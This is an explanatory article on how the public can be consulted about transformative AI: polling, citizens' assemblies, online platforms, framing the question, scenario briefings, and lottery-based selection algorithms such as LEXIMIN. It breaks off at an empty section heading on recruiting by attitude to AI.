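# Public Deliberation and Collective Input on the Future of Transformative AI

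## What is public input on transformative AI, and why seek it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Public input on it means an organised attempt to learn where ordinary people want such AI to lead, and to give their answer to someone with the power to act on it. The body that asks for the input, called the commissioning body, may be a company, a government or an international organisation. Uptake is whatever that body does differently as a result.

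Deliberation is discussion in which people learn about a question, hear reasons from others and may change their minds before they judge. A mini-public is a group chosen by lottery (sortition) to resemble a population and deliberate on its behalf. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days and writes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample before and after small-group discussion to measure how opinion changes. Collective intelligence is a wider idea. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which develops new ways of governing technology, defines it in its white paper as how people "set and execute on collective priorities", so markets and elections count too.

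The Future Society, a think tank, opened its online Global Civic Debate on AI in 2017. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, ran its Worldbuilding Contest. In 2023 Taiwan and CIP introduced online forums on AI called Alignment Assemblies, as TIME reported. That year OpenAI also offered grants for experiments in democratic input, and Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for giving randomly chosen citizens a part in AI governance. Americans took part in a national deliberative poll in October 2025, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes, and a Swiss assembly followed in November. In July 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, launched its white paper. In November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens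 demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations after discussing AI among other topics.

### One question, four methods

By autumn 2026, there was a political dispute in the United States over whether AI development should slow down. Leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but President Trump resisted one because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

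Pollsters ask a representative sample of the population a question with a fixed set of answers, then report the percentages. Polling is fast. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults over five days in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63%, for February, so the two polls agree on this simple question about pace.

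They agree much less on what to do about it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll with two options, in which 8 in 10 voters chose a careful approach over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. These results need not conflict, because someone who supports a pause when it is the only proposal may prefer a slowdown when that is also offered. But a minister could conclude that 30% of the public backs a halt, or nearly two-thirds, depending on the poll.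 *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) accordingly treats polls as broad indicators of how people may judge a proposal.

Organisers of a deliberative process would recruit participants by lottery, brief them, let them question experts for and against a slowdown, and give them hours or days to talk in small groups. A deliberative poll would measure the percentage of participants holding each view before and after deliberation, ideally alongside results from a control group that did not deliberate. A citizens' assembly would write recommendations, such as the conditions for a slowdown, the uses to exempt, and the body that should decide when to resume. These processes involve few people and considerable work. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends on how their county government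 should use AI. Together they put in more than 1,000 hours and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The Swiss assembly also had 40 members, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents their 20 proposals alongside a survey of 734 residents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado discuss a Colorado law on decision-making algorithms. Neither the Snohomish nor the Stanford deliberation was about the pace of AI development.

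On an online platform such as Polis, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Software groups people who vote alike and identifies bridging statements, which win support across groups that otherwise disagree. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) contrasts such systems, which can include many people, with assemblies and deliberative polls, which involve real deliberation but take a lot of each participant's time. On the slowdown question, a platform would show how participants divide into groups and perhaps identify a proposal that every group could accept, such as a compulsory safety test before release. Unless organisers recruit a representative sample, the size of each group reflects only who took part. The Collective Intelligence Project similarly cautions that its Global Dialogues, whose ninth round drew 1,103 people in 69 countries, is a structured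 dialogue and not a nationally representative poll.

A sponsor that wants ideas could hold a prize competition. It might ask for a workable plan to slow AI development in a way that rival countries could verify, open the call to anyone and have judges pick the winners. It would get a handful of developed proposals, some perhaps from people no committee would have thought to invite, but would not learn how many others want them. Since each method produces something different, a sponsor could also use them in sequence: a competition to find options, a platform to narrow them, an assembly to judge them and a poll to see whether the wider public agrees.

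### Reasons for asking

Decisions about transformative AI affect people who have no part in making them. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that a small number of people and institutions, working from a narrow set of assumptions, tend to set the early direction of technologies that change everyone's lives. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) argues that periodic elections, usually seen as the source of consent in a democracy, no longer guarantee inclusive or responsive government on their own. Voters also have no direct say in a company's decision to release a model.

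Consent also has practical value. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on Tom Tyler's research into why people obey rules, which finds that they accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly and act neutrally and respectfully. However, a courteous process could also win acceptance for a decision that officials had already made. Rose (2026) goes further in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, claiming that public input rebuilds trust. His main example is Taiwan, where citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 alongside new digital tools for consultation. Taiwan also changed its government in those six years and handled the start of a pandemic well, so the comparison cannot show how much of the rise was due to the tools.

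People outside the field also know things that experts do not. American administrative law requires agencies to publish proposed rules and take written comments because, in theory, affected people can report real-world effects, catch errors in the analysis and suggest better alternatives. In practice, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), repeat participants who can invest in technical engagement dominate the comments. If so, the value of local knowledge is a reason to recruit people rather than wait for them to comment on a web page. This argument for public input is also strongest for AI already in use, because nobody has lived with transformative AI. People can still say what they would least like to lose in their work and towns.

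The need for a source of values is more particular to AI. A developer has to decide how a model will respond when someone asks for help with a legal but dangerous act, or for an account of a disputed war. Refusing is also a choice, so every option reflects some values. CIP uses "value elicitation" to mean surfacing and combining a group's beliefs, goals and preferences. OpenAI showed an early interest in doing this. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, told Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, that the company was considering how far a broader group of people could settle AI policy questions by deliberating, according to a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Tang described elsewhere an exercise in which CIP and OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 Americans. Before the report was out, Tang interpreted the exercise as showing that nobody wanted OpenAI adjusting "a monoculture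 for everyone", according to another ministry transcript.

The argument proves only that the values must come from somewhere. They could come from law, professional ethics, or each user's own settings. The case for public input is strongest where those sources don't settle the question, for instance where no law applies and one user's preference affects other people.

### Progress, participation and safety

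In its white paper, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) places these reasons within a broader account of how societies govern powerful technology. CIP calls a technology transformative if it is highly likely to alter society significantly. This is a lower threshold than the industrial revolution, and the examples include birth control and air travel. Governing such a technology involves progress (advancing what it can do), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). CIP argues that rival camps each assume one of these goals must be sacrificed, and that each camp fails in a different way.

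Capitalist acceleration, as the white paper calls it, sacrifices safety for progress. Investors fund companies to grow fast, and the public takes part only as consumers and shareholders. Society gets decentralised decisions and useful advances such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but little protection against a start-up that uses CRISPR on pathogens. Authoritarian technocracy sacrifices participation for safety. A few trusted bodies control the dangerous technology and monitor everyone else. CIP's example is China's zero-Covid policy, which ended in protests and a sudden reversal. Shared stagnation sacrifices progress for participation. Its supporters want to spread power and wealth widely and are ready to halt technological investment to do so, which leaves too little spending on things like nuclear power and new medicines.

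CIP proposes research into new institutions to find a fourth path that serves all three goals. The trilemma is a classification illustrated with examples, and CIP exists to build the remedy. CIP also concedes in the white paper that many promising mechanisms lack data on how well they work. Recent polls suggest that the goals may still conflict. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation. If deliberation left those views unchanged, more participation would mean more safety but slower development, a trade-off the public would have chosen.

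### Demand for rules and distrust of those who write them

Polls in the United States have repeatedly found that most people want more regulation of AI, though the size of the majority varies with the wording and the sample. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), by Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California, reports an October 2026 survey of 2,980 Americans. In it, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% answered "too little" in February and March, and 68% in June and July. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts support for more regulation at 66%, up six points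 from December 2025.

Public trust in those likely to write the rules for AI is low. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Labow reported that 39% in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither political party to handle AI well. On data centres, 71% of respondents in the USC survey did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59% said the same of the national government. Even so, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked who should lead on regulation, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure.

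Rose sees two crises of confidence here, in the technology and in the institutions that govern it, and concludes that the public should help set the agenda. The polls alone do not support that conclusion. Navigator's respondents placed the most trust in independent experts outside both government and industry, which supports a technical regulator as much as a mini-public. The figures do establish that a company or government that decides alone starts with very little public trust.

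### Knowledge and urgency

The most serious objection to seeking public input is that the public does not know enough to judge, and that there is no time to teach it. Even advocates of more participation accept part of this. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, faults policymakers for not listening but accepts that the issues are complex and that citizens need to be well informed. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore, a Yale political scientist who has long championed citizens' assemblies, writes that with a few years to spare, the right course would be in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly. She doubts that those years are available, but still wants more people to have a say before the consequential decisions are made.

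The worry about knowledge is easier to answer, because people can learn. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, describes a deliberative poll on whether public authorities should use AI in placing refugees, in a welfare-to-work programme and in parole. Researchers surveyed participants before and after the poll's deliberations and compared them with a control group. Once participants knew more about the concrete cases, they were generally more supportive of using AI. So lay people can learn enough about a technical subject to revise their views, though the outcome depends heavily on what organisers choose to teach them.

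Many questions about transformative AI are not technical. An engineer can estimate the chance that a system will fail, but engineering does not settle how large a chance a society should accept, or in return for what. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but not to diagnosing technical incidents. Diagnosis requires speed and specialist knowledge, and may involve information too dangerous to share widely. Officials have to act in an emergency, but assemblies could set limits on their actions beforehand and later review whether institutions acted legitimately.

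Sceptics are right that an assembly that first meets after a crisis has begun is no use in it. Defenders are also right that expertise gives nobody special authority over acceptable risk. But real questions usually mix facts and values. Whether to slow AI development depends on how likely a catastrophe is at the present pace, whether other countries would slow down too, and how long people would wait for new medicines in exchange for a lower risk. The public should decide how long to wait. Specialists disagree about the likelihood of catastrophe and the behaviour of rival countries, and forecasts from 40 residents would probably add little. The residents could instead answer conditionally, by saying at what estimated risk development should stop, who should bear the burden of the delay and what evidence should allow work to resume. Those answers would still apply if the estimates changed,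 and officials could have them before an emergency.

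## What should the public be asked?

The scope of a process determines what participants discuss and what sort of answer they can give. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (Davies, 2024) sets out options for scope. It was written for Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, and the Iswe Foundation, which promotes global citizens' assemblies. A process can focus on values and vision, on governance and regulation, or on applications and implementation. On values, organisers might ask which jobs people would want humans to keep even if AI did them better. On governance, they might ask which safety tests a developer must pass before releasing a model, and on applications, they might ask whether schools may let AI mark exams.

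Questions about applications are the easiest to explain, and participants in the deliberative poll described by Stanford CDDRL handled questions about refugee placement and parole well. But nobody can list the applications of a system that does not exist yet. Answers about values stay relevant when the technology changes, though they are often too general to act on. For transformative AI, questions about governance are the most likely to produce usable answers, because governments and companies are already writing rules for systems they expect.

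### Five templates for a global process

The options paper draws on interviews and workshops held in mid-2024 and offers five templates. One is a deliberative review of AI summits and scientific reports, in which citizens study and respond to what governments and scientists have produced. Citizens start with evidence already gathered, and their response can arrive when officials are already meeting. However, the summit's organisers will have set the agenda, so citizens reviewing a summit on investment would struggle to raise a slowdown. Officials also have to make time for the results, so Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks leaders to create "docking points", where they would hear and consider evidence from public deliberations around the world.

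An independent global assembly on AI could choose its own agenda, including questions that governments and companies would rather avoid. But people would have the least reason to listen to it, because no government would have asked for its advice. Recruiting people from dozens of countries and translating for them is also expensive.

Distributed dialogues would let organisers in many countries run discussions in their own languages, about effects people have seen locally. The results would be hard to combine. If a group in Kenya has discussed data-labelling jobs and a group in Norway has discussed hospitals, their conclusions do not provide a global view of either subject. A technology-enabled collective intelligence process would put the same questions to everyone online, quickly and at a low cost per person. It would miss people without good internet access and give the rest little time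 to learn, which matters more for transformative AI than for a familiar subject like local transport.

The last template is to add AI to deliberative processes on other topics, for instance by including a session on AI in an assembly on health care. This costs little, and the health ministry is already waiting for the assembly's answer. But an assembly on health care will ask what AI does for patients, and an assembly on schools will ask what it does for pupils. Neither is likely to consider whether anyone should build systems that surpass people at most work. A review tied to a summit looks more promising for that question, since the governments attending could act on the answer. Distributed dialogues are better suited to questions about values, where it is useful to know how countries differ.

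### Who sets the agenda

Commissioning bodies usually set the question. In 2020 six committees of the House of Commons asked the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (Elstub, Carrick and colleagues, 2021) studied the assembly through surveys, interviews and observation. The target was already law, so the committees did not ask whether it was right. They also named topics to drop if time ran short, including freight and the emissions from imported goods. Some members asked why nobody had covered freight, and facilitators often blamed such gaps on a lack of time.

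Parliament had good reason to ask about a target it had already adopted, but a commissioning body can also treat a question as settled to get the answer it wants. A government that asks how AI agents can speed up public services has already decided to use them, and a campaign group that asks how to stop AI companies from endangering us has already decided that the companies are dangerous. In both cases every recommendation will appear to support the commissioning body's view, because participants had no chance to disagree with it. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, finds that the format and focus of climate assemblies affect their outcomes, and that policy actors often decide both.

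A very broad question gives participants more freedom but less time for each part of it. Climate Assembly UK had six weekends for a subject that touches almost every area of policy, whereas two earlier assemblies on electoral reform had six weekends for learning and six more for deliberation. To save time, organisers split the members at random into three topic groups, and some recommendations went to a vote in only one group. Members came to feel that they had less influence on decisions. On a scale from 1 (most influence) to 5 (least), their average rating went from 2.12 after the first weekend to 3.01 after the third. Elstub and colleagues conclude that the broad scope also weakened members' endorsement of the recommendations. Complaints in their interviews support this, but average agreement with the decisions barely changed in their survey, and the change was not statistically significant.

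The Swiss assembly of November 2025 let members choose the issues. According to the EPFL AI Center, which ran the assembly, members identified eight clusters of issues in the first weekend and reduced these to five in the second, merging some and setting one aside. The organisers still influenced the agenda through their choice of speakers. Marcel Salathé of the center gave the opening expert talk, which covered how AI works, what resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Members later recommended lasting funding for AI research, citing EPFL itself and Apertus, a Swiss AI model, as examples. They may well have reached that view without him, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But participants can hardly notice what a briefing leaves out. In a survey held before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.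 Loss of control is not among the five issues, although members asked in their preamble for limits on autonomous decisions by AI.

Elstub and colleagues propose that the commissioning body set a broad area on which it wants advice, and that members choose the specific remit after receiving some initial information. This addresses two weaknesses of a fully open agenda: policymakers may have no interest in the topic, and randomly chosen people may not know enough at the start to pick one. In Brussels, each panel of the permanent climate assembly chooses the next panel's agenda (Elstub, 2024), so the people choosing have already studied the subject. A permanent assembly on AI could do the same, and could drop questions that were no longer relevant.

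### Open questions and closed choices

Open questions about desirable futures can produce ideas that the organisers never thought of, but the answers are harder to count than choices between set policies. The two formats can also give very different impressions of what people want. When the Swiss survey asked respondents to pick up to two priorities for national AI policy from a list, protecting personal data received 36.4% of the choices and preventing unemployment only 9.1%. Yet the assembly made work one of its five issues and proposed a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The assembly's 40 members had four days to think, so wording explains only part of the difference. But in answer to another question, 59% of the same survey respondents said that job losses worried them, and a ministry that had seen only the list of priorities would have concluded that people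 cared little about jobs.

Answers to open questions, by contrast, can be too general to act on. Members of the Swiss assembly agreed in their preamble that AI should serve human beings. Hardly anyone disputes this principle, but it is too vague for officials to carry out. Such statements can also hide disagreements that emerge when people have to divide a fixed budget. It therefore makes sense to begin with open questions and later turn the answers into specific choices. Members of Climate Assembly UK did something similar when they agreed on principles before voting on future scenarios and policy options. The choices should include keeping things as they are. They should also include moderate options as well as drastic ones, because support for a pause in AI development seems to depend heavily on whether pollsters also offer a slowdown.

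### Judging a technology that does not exist yet

Participants have no experience of transformative AI, so they may fall back on films. Avin (2024) warns in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that fiction has to entertain and tends to give AI a robot's body, which distracts from less visible systems. Extreme visions, good and bad, also draw attention away from everything in between. Bringing in experts does not remove the problem, because their predictions tend to be poor and their disagreements can paralyse an audience.

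Scenarios let participants say what they would want if each expert were right. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios built on two uncertainties: whether AI-automated research makes progress fast or progress stays gradual, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Each scenario has a list of assumptions and two endings. In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In one ending, cheap, modest AI spreads through everyday life. In the other, a late breakthrough leads to a wave of automated hacking. For each ending, an assembly could ask members which rules they would want in force beforehand. A rule they want in every case is a safer recommendation than one that makes sense only if progress is fast.

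Forecasts can be conditional in the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predict that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. The FBI put such losses at nearly $21 billion in 2025. Participants can weigh the predicted increase against the benefits of faster progress.

### Stating the forecasts fairly

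Participants will still want to know how likely each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. A briefing that shortened this to "experts expect AGI in 2050" would mislead, because the expert figures imply only about a 40% chance by then (half of 80%). Even that is approximate, because it combines two separate medians.

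A single year also hides the spread of opinion. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Participants should therefore see the range across experts and learn that most of them are unsure of their own answers. Nearly all the forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. A fair briefing would include those claims and mention that the leaders see unreleased systems but also raise money on high expectations. It would also date every figure, since the institute repeats some questions to its panel as AI develops.

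The exact question the experts answered also matters. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert on the panel predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI completes years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The figure for slow progress was 28%. The experts were predicting how a panel would vote, so telling an assembly that rapid progress has a 23% chance would misstate the forecast. An expert certain of moderate progress could still expect a few colleagues to choose "rapid". The panel also had no separate option for stalled progress, so "slow" included it.

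### How scenarios can bias the result

Leaving out a scenario can bias an assembly as much as a loaded question. One of CFG's main conclusions is that non-disruptive scenarios are unlikely, and even "Plateau" ends with many cyberattacks. Participants who read only this set will probably favour strong precautions, because little in it suggests that such precautions are unnecessary. A set of medical breakthroughs and gentle transitions would push them the other way. Titles can also bias participants, who would find it hard to read "A bright winter" and "Decentralised mayhem" with an open mind about which is better. Specific dates can make a scenario less credible. In "Plateau", progress levels off and investment dries up by late 2026. Neither has happened, and participants who notice might dismiss the idea of a plateau altogether, even though only the date was wrong.

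Organisers can commission scenarios from researchers or gather them from online crowds, but people who disagree about AI should check the text. Climate Assembly UK had an advisory panel of 19 people from companies, public bodies and charities, who commented on the briefing material. An assembly on AI could require that someone who expects rapid progress and someone who doubts it both approve every scenario. It could also randomly assign different sets of scenarios to small groups and compare their recommendations. If only the groups that read about a catastrophe wanted a halt, the commissioning body would know that the briefing had produced the result.

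### A worked example

Suppose that a commissioning body in Switzerland starts with the question "What future do we want with AI?" Nobody in particular has to act on the answer, so the first task is to find a decision that someone will soon make. Geneva is due to host the next international AI summit in 2027, and Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* already treats it as an opportunity to bring in citizens' views. The Swiss government will need to decide what to propose there. "What should Switzerland propose at the summit?" has a named decision-maker but is still too broad for a few days' work, so the organisers could limit it to the release of very capable systems. A period from 2028 to 2035 is long enough for the forecasts to diverge and short enough for officials to plan. The question could then read:

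> What conditions, if any, should the Swiss government propose at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva for companies to meet before they release AI that can do most office work better than experienced professionals? The conditions would apply from 2028 to 2035. Strict conditions could delay new medicines and higher incomes, and give an advantage to countries that ignore them. Weak conditions could lead to serious accidents, sudden job losses or a loss of human control.

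Members would choose between no new conditions, published safety tests, approval by an independent body, and no release until the major powers agree. They could also add their own options. They would vote separately under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then say how long a delay they would accept for their chosen condition: one year, five years or as long as it takes. Swiss officials would receive the votes for each scenario, with the majority's and minority's reasons. If the same condition won under all three scenarios, the officials could propose it without waiting for the forecasters to agree.

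The words "if any" let members reject new conditions, and the option of no release lets them reject such AI altogether. But the question leaves out concerns such as children preferring chatbots to friends, which may be a member's main worry. The organisers could spend the first day on the original open question, let members add a trade-off to the official one, and use a separate statement to publish any concerns that still do not fit. Before recruiting anyone, they should test the wording on a few supporters and opponents of a slowdown. If either group can guess which answer the government wants, the question needs rewriting.

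## Who should take part, and how are they chosen?

A commissioning body can recruit participants in four ways: let anyone sign up, pay members of an online survey panel, invite people from organisations with a stake in the subject, or choose people by lottery (sortition). Each method over-represents some groups, which limits whose views the organisers can claim to have gathered.

### Open sign-up and paid panels

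Open sign-up is cheap, and nobody can complain that the organisers shut them out. But people have to hear about the process, care about it and have time to take part, so those who work in AI or campaign on it will be heavily overrepresented. An organised group can also send its members. If 2,000 people sign up and 1,500 of them want a pause in AI development, the organisers learn that at least 1,500 people support a pause, but almost nothing about how many others do. Open sign-up is better for collecting arguments than for measuring opinion, because a good objection is worth reading even if few people share it.

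Online panel companies keep lists of people who answer surveys for money, and can supply a thousand respondents within days, matched to the population by age, sex and region. But the lists leave out people who are rarely online and include many who take surveys often. This matters especially for AI, because people who earn money online probably use it more than average and may have more reason to fear losing work to it. Language requirements can narrow the group further, as when OpenAI surveyed only people who could read English about how its models should behave. Organisers can say that such a sample resembles the population on the matched traits, but they have to assume that it does on all others. Some pollsters reduce this problem by recruiting their panels from random samples of addresses, which costs more.

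### Invited stakeholders

On 26 March 2026 the Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange brought together 99 people from government, the NHS, finance, universities, civic society and the wider public. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls the event a stakeholder assembly rather than a citizens' assembly. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) describes three sessions, on infrastructure, adoption and ethics. After expert talks, participants moved to 13 tables, each with a different open-ended prompt, and talked in pairs, then as a table. Each table wrote three policy actions on cards. Facilitators grouped the cards on a wall and marked duplicates to show where agreement was strongest.

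People who work with a system know where it fails. Participants at several tables reported that findings from research on NHS data do not always reach the clinicians who could use them, and that it is hard to tell who is responsible when a clinical decision informed by AI contributes to harm. Randomly chosen residents would probably have needed much longer to identify either problem.

But the organiser of such an event decides who counts as a stakeholder. The University's report does not explain how it chose the 99 or break them down by age, income or education. Health became one of the main subjects without a prompt from the agenda, which is unsurprising given that health workers and researchers attended. At least 10 of the 13 expert speakers worked for the University. The University also wrote the 16 recommendations. It says the discussions shaped them, but they are not a verbatim record.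 They include long-term funding for the supercomputer the University hosts, and a standing citizens' assembly on AI with the University as its institutional partner. Participants at several tables had independently called for a standing assembly, and both proposals may be good. Still, the Exchange represents at most informed opinion in the sectors that attended, as summarised by an organisation with an interest in the outcome.

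### The two-stage lottery

Sortition has long been used for subjects other than AI. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* uses an OECD database to count 733 deliberative processes with representative groups between 1986 and October 2023.

Organisers first send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people. They may have to choose which cities to invite people from beforehand, and *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) tests methods for doing this with data from a German assembly on nutrition. Response rates are typically between 2% and 5%, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), and graduates accept more readily than other people. A simple draw from the volunteers would reproduce that bias. Even a draw from the whole population can leave out an entire group by chance, as *Boosting Sortition via Proportional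 Representation* (2024) points out. Organisers therefore hold a second lottery with quotas, which might require a panel of 40 to include between 19 and 21 women.

Suppose 400 people volunteer for 40 seats, and only 80 of them have no degree, compared with half of the population. A simple draw would give everyone a 10% chance and seat about eight people without a degree. If the organisers instead reserve 20 seats for people without a degree, each of those 80 volunteers has a 25% chance. The 320 graduates compete for the other 20 seats, so each has a 6.25% chance.

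The quota is less unfair to graduates than it looks, because both groups have the same chance of a seat when counted from the invitation. Suppose the 400 volunteers came from 10,000 letters, half of them sent to people without a degree. Then 80 of the 5,000 people without a degree volunteered (1.6%), as did 320 of the 5,000 graduates (6.4%). The quota offsets this difference in response, so 20 of the 5,000 people invited in each group (0.4%) get a seat.

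However, it cannot make the 80 volunteers resemble the 4,920 people without a degree who ignored the letter. The volunteers are probably more interested in politics or AI. Quotas can also fall short on the trait they cover. The organisers of a 2021 German climate assembly took education into account when choosing its 160 members, but only 18% had the lowest school qualification, compared with 29.6% of the population, according to *Can Deliberative Participatory Fora Cure Representation Gaps in France and Germany?* And quotas for women and for young people do not ensure enough young women, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) notes. Organisers could set a quota for each combination of traits, but with several traits the combinations would soon outnumber the seats.

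### How the selection algorithm works

With a single quota, organisers could draw 20 names from each list. The ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues examined had quotas in four to eight categories, and every volunteer counted towards a quota in each category. Earlier algorithms filled such panels one person at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to lead to a broken quota later. They usually produced a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues ran one of these algorithms, LEGACY, 10,000 times on each assembly's data and found that in nine of the ten assemblies, at least one volunteer had almost no chance of a seat. These volunteers tended to have many traits that were overrepresented among the volunteers, such as a degree.

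The replacement, called LEXIMIN, calculates each person's chance of a seat before it draws a panel. Suppose only three panels of two people would meet the quotas: Ana and Carl, Ana and Dora, or Ben and Eve. If the organisers give Ben and Eve's panel a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, Carl and Dora each have a 25% chance of a seat. If all three panels have an equal chance, the lowest individual chance rises to 33%, though Ana now has 67%. No other lottery can raise the lowest chance further, because Ben, Carl and Dora are on different panels and their chances must add up to 100%.

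LEXIMIN makes the lowest selection chance among volunteers as large as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. A real pool of volunteers has too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the fairest probabilities for them. It adds the panel that would improve fairness most, recalculates, and repeats this until no further panel would help. It then draws one panel using the final probabilities.

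LEXIMIN greatly improved the lowest chance of being selected. In one assembly, 312 people volunteered for 35 seats, so an equal chance would have been 11.2%. The lowest chance was at most 0.32% under LEGACY and 6.7% under LEXIMIN. Across the ten assemblies, LEXIMIN gave the volunteer least likely to be chosen between 26% and 65% of an equal chance. Organisers can also hold the lottery in public. For an assembly in Michigan, they turned the probabilities into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, then drew three digits from lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels included them.

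A large gap in volunteers' chances of selection gives them a reason to lie. In the example with 40 seats, a graduate who claimed to have no degree would roughly quadruple their chance. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) discusses Minimax, an alternative that makes the largest chance as small as possible. This limits what a liar can gain, but it doesn't directly help the volunteer with the smallest chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the draw as random as the quotas permit by giving every valid panel, rather than every volunteer, the same chance. Organisers then have only the quotas to justify. But someone who fits into very few valid panels could again have almost no chance, so LEXIMIN seems the better choice where organisers can check what volunteers tell them. None of these algorithms affects who volunteers.

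### What 40 people can represent

Small groups can miss rare views. If 5% of the population holds a view, the chance that nobody in a random group of 40 holds it is 0.95 to the power 40, or about 13%. There is a further 27% chance that exactly one member holds it and has to defend it alone. In a random group of 100, the chance that nobody holds it falls to 0.6%.

These figures assume a purely random group, but a group of volunteers isn't purely random. For example, 8% of American adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly. A random group of 40 would include about three people with that view on average, and would include none about 4% of the time. If they were half as likely as everyone else to accept an invitation, the expected number would fall below two.

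Votes in a small group are also a poor estimate of public opinion. Even a random group of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a vote of 24 to 16 could come from an evenly divided public. The members have also heard evidence that the public has not. An assembly can fairly claim that people from many walks of life considered the question together and reached their conclusions for the reasons they gave.

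### Seats for the people most affected

An assembly that mirrors the population may consist mostly of people to whom the question matters little. Illustrators and call-centre workers are a small part of any population, but they may be the first to lose their jobs to AI. An assembly on whether companies may replace such workers could easily include none of them, and its members might not realise what they were missing. The argument for reserving seats for these workers is that they know the effects and will be harmed by a mistake.

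However, every reserved seat weakens the claim to represent the public. Someone also has to decide which groups qualify, and lobbies will push for their own. For transformative AI, it may be impossible to say who is most affected. If AI can do most office work, those most affected include most office workers, patients waiting for new medicines, and anyone a serious accident might harm.

Reserved seats make most sense for a narrow question that affects a clearly defined group, such as a plan to build a data centre next to a town. For a broad question, organisers can invite people from affected groups as witnesses, so that the assembly hears about their lives while a cross-section of the public still casts the votes. Because a witness speaks for only an hour and misses most of the members' discussions, organisers should ask some witnesses to come back and comment on the draft recommendations.

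### Recruiting by attitude to AI

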